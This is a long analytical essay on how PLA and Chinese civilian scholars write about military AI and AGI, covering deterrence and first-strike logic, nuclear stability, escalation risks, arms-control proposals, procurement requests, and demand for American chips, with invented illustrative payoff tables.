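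They ask whether AGI could become an "ultimate" deterrent, a force too terrible to use, as nuclear weapons are when each side can destroy the other. They argue that AGI weapons lose much of their deterrent effect if people keep the authority to fire, but that giving the machine that authority makes human lives depend on something with no connection to them. They add that armies have so little experience with AGI that they could easily overestimate what an adversary can do with it.

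They are just as unsure about control. They cite Geoffrey Hinton and note that some research teams think people may be unable to supervise a superintelligent AI. They themselves hold that AI must stay under human control and be "aligned" with human values. On this view, the first country to build AGI would gain an advantage but also create a danger it might not be able to contain.

Rong and Hu come closest to describing a decisive advantage when they discuss unequal opponents. They write that the weaker side "may have no opportunity to act at all" and ask whether simulations could settle a war before it starts. They pose much of this as questions, and they conclude more conservatively that war would still mean forcing an enemy to submit and that AGI could not grasp war's practical side.

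The article ends with two priorities: learning to work with AGI and guarding against "an adversary's AGI surprise strike". The Chinese word translated as "surprise strike", 突袭, means a sudden military attack, so the concern is an attack, not just a rival's research breakthrough.

The United States is the obvious candidate for this adversary. Two months earlier, a commission that advises Congress on China had recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. But Rong and Hu's fear applies to many possible opponents. They expect AGI weapons to spread easily because such weapons would be cheaper and simpler to use than nuclear, biological or chemical ones, and they foresee countries rushing immature versions into battle.

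### When striking first is the best defense

Rong and Hu question the hope that AGI will make war rarer. That hope draws on the historian Geoffrey Blainey's argument that wars begin when states misjudge each other's strength or will, since AGI should reduce such mistakes. They reply that not all wars start this way, and that AGI is opaque and unpredictable. Drawing on unnamed scholars, they add that its predictions could make leaders overconfident. They also warn that if AGI favors the attacker, the best defense is to strike first.

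They don't work this out, but a small example shows when it holds. Suppose two countries are in a crisis, and each must wait or strike. The payoffs are invented and illustrate only the logic. If both wait, each gets 0. A country that waits while the other strikes gets −10. Let *p* be one country's estimate of the chance that the other is about to strike.

| Case | Payoff for striking a rival that waits | Payoff to each if both strike | Striking is better when *p* is above |
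|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise helps the attacker | −2 | −6 | 1/3 |
| AI makes surprise more effective | −1 | −6 | 1/5 |
| Both sides can surely retaliate | −9 | −10 | 1, so never |

In the first case, waiting gives an average of −10*p* and striking gives −6*p* − 2(1 − *p*), so striking is better once *p* passes one third. In general, the threshold is *c*/(*c* + *d*), where *c* is what a country loses by attacking a rival that would have waited, and *d* is what it saves by striking instead of waiting when the rival attacks. In the first case, *c* is 2 and *d* is 4.

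Both countries prefer peace in all three cases, since its payoff of 0 is the highest either can get, but they may still fight out of fear. In the second case, AI reduces the attacker's losses from a first strike, so a country has reason to strike if it sees even a one-in-five chance that the other will. Each country also knows that the other's threshold has fallen, which is a reason to raise its own estimate of *p*.

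This logic fails in the third case, secure retaliation, where each country has weapons that would survive any attack. The attacker then suffers almost as much as the victim. Striking first saves nothing (*d* is 0), so waiting is better unless an attack is certain, in which case the two choices are equally bad. Fast, powerful weapons therefore don't make attack the best defense unless a first strike would destroy most of what the other side could use to hit back.

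Overconfidence is a more serious problem than Rong and Hu's brief treatment suggests, because leaders act on what they believe about these payoffs. A leader whose software wrongly indicates that every enemy missile has been located will act as if in the second case when actually in the third. Rong and Hu mention mutual destruction as the model of an ultimate deterrent, but they do not consider whether it would still deter attacks after AGI is developed.

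### AGI or general-purpose AI?

Foreign researchers disagree about whether Chinese leaders are pursuing AGI at all, partly because the Chinese term 通用人工智能 can mean either AGI or "general-purpose AI". In October 2025, Matthew Johnson argued for the Jamestown Foundation that AGI had "quietly become central" to Beijing's strategy. In June 2025, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge had found little evidence of a Chinese AGI effort directed from the top, and thought the story of a race served Western companies' interests. Kyle Chan of the American research organization RAND reached a similar view in February 2026, noting that policy documents rarely referred to AGI and that Xi did not mention it at a Politburo study session on AI in April 2025.

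The translator thinks Johnson relied on the ambiguous term without addressing its ambiguity, and that much of Johnson's evidence fits "general-purpose AI" better. China's AI+ plan of August 2025 supports this criticism, because its targets of 70 percent adoption by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030 are about spreading software through the economy. But Ó hÉigeartaigh conceded having no insight into China's defense sector, so the skeptics' case is strongest for civilian policy.

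In one military text, Rong and Hu's article, the Chinese term fairly clearly refers to artificial general intelligence (AGI) rather than "general-purpose AI". Rong and Hu give the term once and then use the English letters "AGI" throughout, which the translator takes as a sign that they mean AGI. The editor's definition is better evidence because it refers to human-level intelligence, which general-purpose AI need not have. The article therefore shows that PLA scholars were discussing AGI in public by January 2025, but not that the PLA had a program to build it.

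Other texts can mean AGI without using the English letters, so the letters are not a reliable test. A 2026 collection from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理*, includes an essay by Lu Chuanying comparing Chinese and American paths to "AGI", written in English letters. The introduction gives the same topic as 通用人工智能, which there clearly means AGI. Johnson's reading is therefore sometimes right, and a count of the Chinese term can't settle the question in either direction. The Tsinghua center and the Brookings Institution have held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI since 2019, and each has published three reports on terminology.

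Chinese companies are more open about their aims than the government is. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has said, "Our destination is AGI." Liang's ambition doesn't show what the PLA wants, although the PLA could later use what companies like DeepSeek build.

### Later PLA writing

The translator found no follow-up to the article and thought PLA writing in 2025 and 2026 had turned to practical subjects such as deploying DeepSeek's models and connecting command systems. PLA Daily articles from the autumn of 2026 fit that description. On November 3, People's Daily Online carried a PLA Daily article titled *浅析AI赋能机理* ("a brief analysis of how AI enables"), which uses the word Rong and Hu had rejected, "enable" (赋能). Like Rong and Hu, it credits AI with changing how armies win wars, so the disagreement is smaller than the difference in wording suggests.

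Another PLA Daily article from that day, *智能时代如何从战争中学习战争* ("how to learn war from war in the intelligent age"), comes closer to the idea of AI that improves itself. It describes combat systems that learn, reorganize and upgrade during a war by absorbing experience and repairing their weak points. But it is about a fighting force improving itself, not an AI model designing a better one. PLA writing on AI-driven research is hard to find, although Rong and Hu thought faster science would be AGI's most important effect.

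Two weeks after Rong and Hu asked what AI might do to military theory, Li Shuwu (2026) took up the same subject more hopefully in *智能化技术赋能军事理论转化运用*. Li wanted software to turn abstract theory into modules that units could test and combine, and recommended simulations and knowledge graphs, which map how facts and concepts relate. These are tools for a staff college, much more modest than the upheaval Rong and Hu had imagined.

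The fear of a lasting lead is strongest in Zhang Xicheng's (2026) short PLA Daily essay of November 25, *在智能化赛道上奋勇争先* ("strive to be first on the intelligentized track"). Zhang compared preparing for intelligentized war to a quiz question that the PLA must answer before its rivals press the buzzer. Zhang warned that an army even half a beat slow would find it hard to get another chance to "overtake on the curve," a slogan other writers had used to express hope.

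Zhang did not say which rival might win, and did not think better machines would be enough. Zhang said that some units had received new equipment but still planned by old habits, and that a weapon without data links or trained people was just a "technological ornament". *军规先于算法* ("military rules before algorithms"), which PLA Daily published around October 1, similarly argues that muskets, tanks and nuclear weapons changed war through organization, tactics and command, not technology alone. An officer who accepts this would expect an American lead in AI to matter only to the extent that American forces reorganize around it.

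*理解把握智能化战争认知方式变革* (Zhang Guangshan and Meng Guangteng, 2026) describes a force whose soldiers, drones and headquarters all help judge the situation. If an attack knocked out a command post, the rest of the force could keep going. Zhang and Meng were writing about command in general, but such a force would also have less to fear from a surprise attack, and so less reason to strike first.

### "Super intelligence" as an American slogan

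On September 29, 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", giving Chinese analysts a new term to interpret. Terrill (2026) reports in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* that some experts call the new name more aspirational than accurate. On October 4, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal work on the technology.

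PLA assessments of the US superintelligence task force are hard to find. Liu Dian, a civilian at Fudan University, told China's state radio in *美成立“超级智能特别工作组”,有何意图?* (2026) that the new name did not mean a real change in American strategy. Liu thought the White House wanted to rally investors and the public, justify more spending, and claim the right to define the technology. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, is one of the task force's four leaders, and Liu expected the Pentagon to focus on connecting AI models with combat needs.

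In a title, Mei Yang (2026), another civilian commentator, made the stronger claim that the United States was turning AI into a project of national strategic competition. In September, when Trump first promised an "AI Force", the news site China.com noted that the plan had neither funding nor approval from Congress. The site expected the plan to produce a White House office that would coordinate the industry and have few direct links to the military.

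None of these commentators took the name as evidence that the United States had built a superintelligent machine. But the order creates a problem for researchers much like the one with AGI, because "super intelligence" (超级智能) in a Chinese article about the United States may now be only the American government's word for AI.

### Could AI expose China's nuclear forces?

Writing about AI and strategic stability in 2025, the civilian scholars Ding and Jiang addressed the question Rong and Hu had left open. They argued that American military AI threatens both crisis stability and arms race stability, two concepts from American nuclear theory. Crisis stability is high when neither side has a strong motive to launch first, and arms race stability is high when one side's new weapons don't push the other to build more.

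China's policy is never to use nuclear weapons first, so its deterrent depends on weapons that survive an attack. Ding and Jiang describe how AI could weaken it in stages:

- Software sorts images and signals to find launch sites, mobile missiles and submarines.
- Improved aircraft and missiles get through Chinese defenses and destroy them.
- Missile defenses, also improved by AI, stop some of the missiles that China fires back.

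The last two stages depend on the first. A defense that could never stop a full Chinese attack might stop a few surviving missiles, but only if the search had gone well. Ding and Jiang fear that AI will move the United States from the third case in the earlier example toward the second. They don't claim this has happened, and they write "may" at nearly every step of the argument.

Their argument rests on limited evidence. They cite a 2015 journal article for the claim that American stealth drones can secretly drop sensors to help track mobile missiles, and they rely on a 2018 Reuters report for their account of a secret program to find hidden missiles. Pathfinder, the AI system they describe at the command that defends North American airspace, had tracked small drones, but that is little evidence that it could help stop ballistic missiles. They also suggest that the B-21 bomber might one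 day deliver nuclear weapons without a crew, which they infer from plans for an uncrewed version.

Other Chinese civilians disagreed. Jia Zifang and Wang Dong (2020), in *人工智能技术对战争形态的影响及其战略意义* ("the effect of AI on the form of war and its strategic significance"), saw AI as a tool for processing data by explicit rules. They expected it to strengthen the great powers' conventional deterrence and leave nuclear stability intact. They thought it might even help preserve the fragile balance between those powers, partly because decentralized networks survive attacks better. Liu and Li thought AI would weaken nuclear deterrence, but for a different reason: it is hard to trace and spreads easily.

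Jia and Wang wrote before the latest models, but the main difficulty they leave for Ding and Jiang's argument still applies. Making missiles "easier to find" isn't enough for a disarming strike, because American forces would have to locate nearly all of them at the same time and track them until American weapons arrived. A few surviving missiles could still destroy cities, and no American president could be sure in advance that none would survive. Ding and Jiang have good grounds to worry about the trend, but they don't show that China's ability to retaliate is close to failing.

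A Chinese leader might not want to wait for proof. Ding and Jiang list what China is already doing in response, including the mobile DF-41 missile, better concealment, and electronic and laser weapons that could interfere with American surveillance. They present these as measures that American policy has forced on China. American planners could just as easily see them as a threat and respond with still more AI, which is the arms race the two scholars predict.

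### Escalation that nobody intends

PLA authors are more worried about losing control of a crisis than about an American disarming strike. The main evidence is Bresnick's *Could AI Lead to the Escalation of Conflict?* (2024), which draws on the same research as the study of obstacles to Chinese military AI. Almost every article it reviewed that discussed escalation concluded that AI would make dangerous spirals harder to stop.

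Scholars at the National University of Defense Technology wrote that large-scale military use of AI would increase the "uncertainty and uncontrollability" of crises. Others with air force ties agreed. Some feared that countries would rush untested weapons into service, and others feared that autonomous weapons could push both sides toward "infinite escalation".

Ding and Jiang explain how this could happen even if people formally keep the decision to launch. They cite a Carnegie Mellon University team that cut the time for a military decision from about 20 minutes to 20 seconds. A commander under such time pressure may approve whatever the software proposes. Their example is Lavender, an Israeli system for choosing targets in Gaza, whose operators said they did little more than approve its output.

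The software would be least reliable in this situation. It has few examples of nuclear crises to learn from. It may be unable to tell an attack on conventional forces from one on nuclear forces when both share a base. An enemy could feed it false radar signals. Ding and Jiang also worry that American developers could build hostility toward China into a system, which would make it more likely to recommend an attack.

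Jamestown reports a similar warning from Zhang Gaosheng of the China Institute of International Studies, who wrote in April 2025 that AI in nuclear command systems would raise the risk of escalation. In *推动智能向善,共筑安全屏障* (PLA Daily, September 15, 2026), Xie Siqiang of the Academy of Military Sciences wrote that biased data could magnify strategic misjudgments and that runaway autonomous systems could escalate a conflict. Xie wrote the essay for the opening of the Xiangshan Forum, a defense conference that China hosts for foreign officials, so it was partly diplomacy.

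The articles in Bresnick's review are less open to that suspicion because they appeared in Chinese academic journals. They also depart from established PLA theory. According to official guidance from 2013, measured escalation can help China reach political goals, and many PLA strategists have been confident that they can control a conventional crisis. If AI makes crises uncontrollable, China can no longer rely on measured escalation to reach those goals.

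The review has limits. Bresnick's search terms included strategic stability, and people who write about AI and stability usually do so because they see a problem. Bresnick also stressed that none of the articles is official guidance, and saw no sign that Beijing would soon change how it handles crises.

### Arms limits while building

Ding and Jiang want limits on military AI, starting with nuclear weapons. They say people should make every launch decision, with several layers of human checks. They also say nuclear powers should give up "launch on warning", the practice of firing as soon as sensors report incoming missiles, because a false alarm could start a war. For China and the United States, they suggest strict testing, better hotlines, advance notice of sensitive actions, and promises not to use immature technology or attack each other's nuclear AI systems.

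The two countries have begun discussing some of this. Their presidents discussed human control of nuclear weapons in Lima in November 2024, and at their summit in Beijing in May 2026 they agreed to hold government talks on AI, according to the Tsinghua center. Just before the summit, Wang (2026) reported in the South China Morning Post article *Could military AI use be on the agenda* that the two sides might struggle to agree on military uses.

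Beijing calls for limits on military AI while building its own. In March 2026, a military spokesman named intelligentization as a defense spending priority for the first time, according to Guo's *国防支出首提“智能化”* (2026). In August, Semafor's *China’s military unveils AI system for coordinating air strikes* (2026) reported on software that helps Chinese commanders rank targets and assign forces. Ding and Jiang openly support both policies. They want China to improve its AI weapons enough to make up for its military inferiority, and to lead in writing global rules that would restrain the American pursuit of absolute superiority.

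The objection is strong against general Chinese appeals for restraint, because China is behind and rules that slow the leader would hurt it less while it catches up. The objection is weaker against the narrower proposals. Software for planning conventional air strikes doesn't break a promise that people will control nuclear weapons, and the United States has made that promise too. Both countries would lose from an accidental nuclear war, whichever has the better AI.

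Verification is a harder problem, as Ding and Jiang explain. Inspectors can count missiles and visit nuclear plants, but military AI may run on ordinary computers and change within weeks. Even with full access, inspectors might not understand what a model would do. Neither government could confirm that the other kept people in charge of its launch decisions, so the pledge would depend on each side's own fear of losing control.

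Human control also does nothing about the danger that Ding and Jiang put first, because a president could personally order a disarming strike after AI had located the targets. None of their proposals would stop either country from using AI to search for the other's missiles, so China would have to protect its deterrent by building and hiding more weapons. Until China felt safe, it would also have a reason to keep launch on warning, which allows missiles to be fired before an incoming attack can destroy them. Ding and Jiang want nuclear powers to abandon that practice.

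## What build-up do they prescribe, and do purchases follow it?

PLA authors want AI in almost every step of fighting and supply, and the PLA's public requests to industry cover many of the same uses. The clearest mismatch is over foreign technology. A general praises self-reliance in his writing, while the PLA and laboratories that serve it look for American-designed chips. Most of the program also predates the American contracts and operations that PLA authors now cite in its favor.

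The RAND review by Wang and colleagues gives the broadest account of what Chinese military analysts want built. They sorted the research into four themes: AI in each part of the kill chain, information shared between domains (such as land, sea, air and space), cooperation among many machines, and data transmission. Logistics came up less in the journals but often in the official press.

### AI in each step of the kill chain

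In 2025, Gao and Chen, of an air defense brigade in the Eastern Theater Command, made one of the more concrete proposals, which was to assign weapons by "order" and "dispatch" (订单, 派单), terms used by Chinese ride-hailing and delivery apps. Headquarters would issue a live list of targets, and a decision-support system would estimate how well each weapon could hit each target, assign the tasks and connect the units involved. Planners would no longer decide in advance which unit strikes which target.

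A small example shows the possible gain from such software. Suppose two launchers face two targets, and each launcher can fire once. The numbers are invented, and each is the chance that a launcher hits a target.

| | Target 1 | Target 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Launcher A | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Launcher B | 0.8 | 0.3 |

If launcher A takes its best shot, at target 1, launcher B has to fire at target 2, and the two can expect 0.9 + 0.3 = 1.2 hits. If they swap targets, they can expect 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6. Ten launchers and ten targets can be paired in more than 3.6 million ways, far too many for an officer to compare by hand.

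An ordinary optimization program can find the best pairing once it has the table. Filling in the table from radar returns and other sensor data while the targets move is harder, and AI might help with that. Errors in the table can cancel the gain. If launcher B's real chance against target 1 is 0.3 instead of 0.8, the swap yields 1.1 expected hits, and the crews would have done better without the software.

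Much of the engineering research that Wang and colleagues found would help fill in that table. Some researchers train software to recognize types of radar jamming or identify an enemy radar's mode. Others work on recognizing flight patterns, sharpening underwater images, tracking ships, planning missile trajectories and guiding weapons in the last part of their flight. In 2022, four researchers at the PLA's Air Force Engineering University studied how to predict an approaching unmanned aircraft's mission. A defender needs to know whether the aircraft is a scout, an attacker or a decoy before firing an interceptor at it.

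Senior officers describe the goal more grandly. Major General Zeng Haiqing of the Henan Provincial Military District wrote of "instant kills" by combat systems that can "see, understand, learn, and think". The journal papers each deal with a much narrower problem, such as one sensor or one guidance method, and are better evidence of how far the work has progressed.

Wang and colleagues also doubt that AI can speed up every step equally. Existing software is well suited to finding and classifying targets. Choosing what to do in a confused battle requires a reliable model of how the world works, including causes and consequences, and they judged that the AI systems of late 2025 lacked one. AI has advanced quickly since then, so that limit may be looser now, but choosing what to do is probably still harder to automate than finding and classifying targets.

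### Shared information, swarms and data links

PLA authors complain that intelligence systems built for one domain work in isolation, so no commander has the full picture. To combine their data, software must work out which reports describe the same object. Suppose a satellite photographs an unidentified ship, and 20 minutes later a coastal station picks up a naval radar 15 kilometers from where the ship was photographed. At 30 knots a ship covers about 18 kilometers in that time, so both sensors may have found the same vessel. If the radar signal came from 40 kilometers away, there must be a second ship. In a crowded sea, software has to make thousands of these judgments, and every position has some error. The researchers in the RAND review were working on this kind of fusion, on planning missions across domains, and on a platform that would let different organizations share equipment test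 data.

Cooperation among many machines mostly means drone swarms. To search a stretch of sea, a swarm has to divide the area, plan routes that avoid collisions, keep formation, and reassign the work when some drones are lost. Wang and colleagues found studies of each of these problems, and of swarms for area defense, air combat and strikes on several targets at once. Researchers at the National University of Defense Technology expect unmanned systems to eventually equal crewed ones in number and to become the "main actors" in war.

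There is some evidence of practical progress. In January 2026, Chinese state television reported that researchers at the same university had tested their algorithms on real drones, and that one operator could control more than 200 of them as they flew in formation and divided up reconnaissance tasks. Video has also shown the uncrewed GJ-11 aircraft flying with a J-20 fighter. Neither the report nor the video shows how the machines would perform against jamming or enemy fire, and RAND's reviewers still considered swarms a capability in development.

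All of this depends on data links. Zhou Xiaoli, of the same university, called the battlefield network the foundation of the kill chain. PLA writers rarely discuss in public what would happen if the network failed, but the engineers are working on more bandwidth, shorter delays, detection of malicious interference, and ways to limit the damage when a link drops. A jammer can stop a drone that sends video to headquarters and waits for instructions, but a drone that recognizes its target with its own software needs to send much less data. Wang and colleagues therefore suggest watching whether better autonomy makes the links less important, although people can't easily call back a drone that works without a link.

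### Supply and training

Reports of actual use are more common away from the front line. According to Wang and colleagues, local units of the army, navy and air force have reported using AI to manage warehouses, and are moving toward fully automated ones that can fill urgent orders quickly. Researchers have proposed software to predict how much fuel aircraft will need, when trucks will arrive at a port, and how long the bearings in navigation equipment will last. A unit that knows a bearing has a month left can replace it before an operation, so that the equipment doesn't fail during one.

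Tang Xueqin and colleagues, of the PLA's logistics engineering university, argue that supply limits how fast and on what scale the PLA can strike. Their proposals range from adjusting deliveries as a battle changes to using humanoid robots to repair equipment at the front. They say this can't happen yet because robots don't have enough power or control of movement, and the algorithms aren't reliable enough.

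Official media cover AI in logistics in more depth than AI in weapons, but journals publish far more studies on weapons than on logistics. Secrecy is a likely reason, since a newspaper can show a warehouse more safely than a targeting system. Someone who followed only the news would therefore overestimate how much of the PLA's effort goes into logistics.

Training is the other area with many reports of use. In October 2026 PLA Daily sent reporters to a Rocket Force brigade that had used AI to upgrade its simulation system. In the exercise they watched, the system simulated an unidentified aircraft approaching at an altitude of 1,000 meters. Officers in the training center ordered real jamming and air defense teams at distant positions to respond. The jamming failed, and a crew had to track the aircraft, a drone, and prepare to shoot it down as it came within a kilometer.

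The brigade's soldiers said their older simulator had felt like "playing a game". The new one copies the movements of real equipment into the simulation and runs an opposing force that adapts. It also records how quickly each team reacts and where cooperation breaks down, whereas evaluators used to rely partly on their impressions. This could help with the PLA's shortage of combat data, though soldiers can learn from a simulated enemy only what its designers know about the real one. The article gives no figures for how much the soldiers had improved and ends with a call to master AI, so it is better evidence that the brigade uses the system than that the system works well.

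### How much should the machine decide?

In August 2026, two articles in *China Military Science* discussed AI in command, the part of the kill chain that RAND's reviewers thought hardest to automate. The accounts available abroad come from a Bloomberg report, which the Ukrainian news site InternetUA published in translation. One author, a major general whose name in the Ukrainian text corresponds to Zhu Xiaoqian, heads the PLA's Army Engineering University. Zhu wants the PLA to collect and analyze huge amounts of combat data so that commanders can see the situation in real time. Algorithms should then produce the best plans, and AI should automate decisions as the battle unfolds.

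The second article, by scholars from Zhu's university and the National University of Defense Technology, is more cautious about the machine's role. It proposes strengthening joint decision-making by people and machines, with software helping commanders process information and draw up plans. The two positions may be close, because "automated decisions" could mean choosing a radar frequency or choosing whom to attack. But only the second article's proposal clearly fits the defense ministry's statement in March that people must lead the military use of AI.

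A PLA Daily article of November 24 by Zhang Guangshan and Meng Guangteng gives a more detailed division of labor, in which people judge the nature of a situation and machines do the measuring (人脑定性、机器定量). They also argue against searching for a single best plan, because the best plan keeps changing in a fast battle. Instead, software should quickly list several options, estimate each one's chance of success and cost, and let the commander pick the most adaptable. They think commanders now have too much information, where they once had too little, and that software should remove redundant or unreliable information before a commander sees it. This filter would have great influence over a commander's decisions, since the commander couldn't consider any report it had discarded.

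These signed articles show what senior military academics recommend, not what the Central Military Commission has approved. Xi's own remarks carry much more authority but are far less detailed. At a July 2026 Politburo study session on modernizing the armed forces, he called for wider military use of unmanned technology and AI, according to the same Bloomberg report. His remarks don't settle whether software should advise or decide.

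PLA Daily continued the campaign with its October 24 article on grasping the momentum of military intelligentization. On November 3 the newspaper called the study of how AI enables operations the key to gaining an advantage, and said AI helps at every stage of an operation. By November 25 Zhang Xicheng was asking for more practical steps. He wrote that equipment kept in a laboratory or on a display stand will not become fighting power, and that units should use AI-assisted analysis and crewed-uncrewed teams throughout their training, against realistic opposition. He also wanted people trained in both algorithms and tactics.

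Wang and colleagues describe an unusual 2025 proposal for finding such people. A group of Chinese researchers suggested introducing AI first in major national construction projects and having PLA personnel work there temporarily to learn how to use it. Some writers in the wider debate also hope AI can make up for weak officers.

### What the PLA asks industry for

This writing can be checked against purchasing documents, because a unit that issues a request has to say what it wants built. *China's Military AI Wish List*, by Probasco and colleagues, examines thousands of requests dated from January 1, 2023 to December 31, 2024 and concerning nine functions: command, control, communications, computers, cyber operations, intelligence, surveillance, reconnaissance and targeting. These cover most of the kill chain but not supply, so the study can't show whether the PLA is buying the logistics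 software its newspapers praise.

The main finding in CSET's *Summary of "China's Military AI Wish List"* is that the PLA wants AI in every domain. The three researchers' essay in Foreign Affairs draws on a similar set of documents, covering about three years. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* lists some of what they found, including unmanned combat vehicles, cyber defense, ship tracking, drone swarms, autonomous decision-making and tools for making deepfakes (fabricated video or audio of real people).

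The purchase requests overlap considerably with the journals. For example, units ask for software that tracks ships, which is a problem engineers study. The deepfake tools have no obvious counterpart in RAND's four themes, partly because RAND's reviewers left the subject mostly to earlier studies. But the tools fit Zhu's article, which put cognitive warfare, including psychological operations, at the center of advanced combat power.

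The Decoder writes that the PLA "is testing" these systems, but a request doesn't show that testing has begun. A unit that wants ship-tracking software publishes its requirements and waits for bids. It may get none it likes, or cancel the project. If it picks a supplier, the supplier has to build a prototype, which may fail. Even a good prototype has to work with existing radars and launchers, reach other units, and win its users' trust. Each of these steps can take years, and Bresnick's 59 articles describe trouble at several of them. Probasco and colleagues recommend continued monitoring of such documents to catch early signs of deployment, which suggests they don't treat the requests as proof of it.

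The requests could also understate what the PLA is doing. It has good reason to keep its most sensitive projects out of public notices, so the open documents probably overrepresent ordinary ones. Counting requests also gives a small software order the same weight as a major weapons project.

The documents reveal the PLA's pace, which theoretical articles rarely discuss. Probasco and colleagues found that the PLA has embraced prototypes and short deadlines. Ordering many trial versions can let the PLA drop failures cheaply and learn from them. It could also leave the PLA with many prototypes and few working systems, which is close to Zhang Xicheng's complaint in November 2026.

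Setting the requests beside other reports gives a rough idea of how far each task has progressed.

| Task | Requests to industry | Reports of tests or use |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking ships | Yes | Research papers only, in RAND's review |
| Planning strikes | Yes, including autonomous decision-making | Software that ranks targets and assigns forces, reported in August 2026 |
| Drone swarms | Yes | A test with one operator and more than 200 drones |
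| Supply | Outside the CSET study | AI in warehouses of the army, navy and air force |
| Simulated training | Outside the CSET study | The Rocket Force brigade, among many others |

The analysts recommend concentrating investment in a few areas, but the PLA's procurement wish list covers every domain. Zhu argued that China can gain relatively large strategic advantages from fairly small investments, and named hypersonic weapons, antiship ballistic missiles and unmanned systems as the places to seek breakthroughs. Similarly, the Taiwanese scholars Chai and Hsieh expected the PLA to focus on particular kinds of operation. The breadth of the wish list may mean that the PLA is trying many things before it chooses, or that separate units are each buying for themselves, which would make the problem of incompatible equipment worse.

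### Military-civil fusion in practice

Military-civil fusion is China's policy of drawing civilian firms and universities into military development. Contract awards are the best evidence of how the policy works. They are also one step closer to a real system than requests are, because the PLA has already chosen a supplier. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* draws on 2,857 notices of AI-related awards that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024, the same years as the wish list. It identifies 1,560 organizations that won at least one award and examines 338 of them more closely.

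That is fewer than two awards per organization on average, so the PLA has many suppliers and most win few awards. Having many suppliers gives it more ideas to choose from and makes it hard for any one company to dictate terms to it, as the Pentagon feared Anthropic might. But those suppliers also have to make their products work together. PLA engineers were complaining about missing standards before 2023, and adding hundreds of suppliers would not by itself fix that. The number of suppliers isn't comparable with the Pentagon's eight companies on classified networks, because the American military also buys AI-related work from many smaller contractors.

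Chinese civilian companies can help the PLA without winning military contracts. Wang and colleagues expect the PLA to borrow warehouse automation from Chinese factories, as well as civilian drones and self-driving vehicles, though the reviewers found relatively little PLA research on autonomous transport. A delivery truck that drives itself through a mapped city may also do badly on a cratered road without satellite navigation. But the PLA would start from existing products, and Chinese companies would have paid for most of the development.

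RAND's reviewers single out humanoid robots as a source of PLA confidence, because China expects to control the whole supply chain. If the robots worked, they could make up for the PLA's lack of professional maintenance staff. Tang Xueqin's doubts about their power and reliability suggest that this confidence goes well beyond what the robots can do now.

### Language models and American chips

With language models, the PLA's purchases and practice may be ahead of its theory. Recorded Future's finding on intelligence work suggests that the PLA already uses them, and PLA writers now discuss deploying models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Their writing shows interest, and probably some use, but does not show how much a headquarters relies on the models.

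Procurement records may miss much of this use. DeepSeek's models are open, so a military laboratory can download one without buying a license that would appear in a contract notice. The laboratory still needs hardware, and procurement records show more about those purchases.

Probasco and colleagues found evidence that the PLA was seeking advanced chips designed in the United States and using language models trained on American processors. All the requests they read date from after the American chip restrictions of October 2022, so the restrictions had not ended the demand. Bloomberg reported separately that at least seven university laboratories that support the Chinese military had tried to get advanced Nvidia chips. The universities included Beihang and Northwestern Polytechnical, which both belong to the "Seven Sons of National Defense", a group of elite universities with close ties to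 the arms industry.

Attempts to buy chips don't prove that these universities got them, and they also do civilian research that needs computing power. Both sources still indicate that institutions close to the PLA prefer American designs when they can get them. This preference fits badly with Zhu's argument that self-reliance in new technology can be an advantage. But his examples were missiles and unmanned systems, which China already builds itself, and engineers who believe in domestic chips for 2035 may still want Nvidia processors now.

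*The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (CSET, 2026) firmly concludes that relaxing export controls would help the PLA. The evidence supports this conclusion, but there is little evidence of how much it would help. Models that run on modest hardware may be enough for sorting intelligence reports, while training a new model on large collections of military images would take much more computing power. How far the PLA would fall behind without American chips depends on how much of that kind of training it does and how good the Chinese substitutes are.

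### Older plans and newer arguments

Recent American moves are unlikely to have started the build-up, given the dates. The requests in the CSET study began before Replicator and ended in December 2024, seven months before the Pentagon's first large contracts with leading AI companies and more than a year before the war in Iran. Wang and colleagues found swarms, predictive maintenance and unmanned supply vehicles in articles from before August 2025, though PLA Daily's commentary of April 2026 presented them as needs that the Iran war had made urgent. The military spokesman named intelligentization as a spending priority in March 2026, within weeks of the first strikes on Iran, which was too soon for the war to have shaped much of that year's budget.

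The broad goals are older still. Xi told the PLA in 2017 to speed up intelligentization, and the defense scholars Bresnick studied described AI in 2020 to 2022 as a chance to catch up with or surpass the United States. Stokes (2024), in testimony to the commission that advises Congress on China, described AI as central to the PLA's modernization program, which has targets for 2035 and the middle of the century.

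However, Kania's study and Li Minghai's alarm over the Third Offset Strategy showed that those earlier plans were partly a response to America. The build-up therefore looks like a slow response to American policy of the 2010s. Later American successes have helped to justify it and may also have sped it up. Xi's July remarks came five months after the Iran war began, but he had said similar things before the war, so the timing is weak evidence either way.

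Domestic policy also drives the build-up. In March 2025 Xi told military delegates to accelerate "new quality combat power". Wang and colleagues link this phrase to hopes of transforming the commercial economy as well as the armed forces. They also note that the PLA's interests in AI differ little from those of other militaries. Any army with radars, drones and too much data would want software to sort the data and direct the drones, so a Chinese program that resembles an American one is not necessarily a copy.

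## Which American weaknesses do they propose to attack?

PLA authors propose to attack the data, communications, computers and algorithms that American military AI depends on, as well as the people who use it. They also hope that large numbers of cheap unmanned weapons can wear down a smaller number of expensive American ones. Deception and jamming are the most convincing proposals, because armies have long used both and the PLA already practices them. Corrupting American algorithms is much less certain to work. The PLA is building nearly all of the same weaknesses into its own forces.

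### System destruction

System destruction is the PLA idea of winning by breaking the links that let an enemy force work as a whole, instead of destroying it unit by unit. Probasco and colleagues quote the Pentagon's view that this is probably China's "principal theory guiding its way of war". The main targets are communication networks, sensors and command systems. In the related concept of Multi-Domain Precision Warfare, AI helps find the weakest of these targets.

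Suppose a strike requires five steps to succeed in a row: a sensor sees the target, a link carries the report, software identifies the target, a commander decides, and a weapon receives the order. The percentages in this example are invented.

| Condition of the force | Chance that all five steps work |
|---|---|
| Every step works 95% of the time | 77% |
| Jamming cuts one link to 50% | 41% |
| The same, with a second independent link at 50% | 61% |
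| The same, with a third | 71% |

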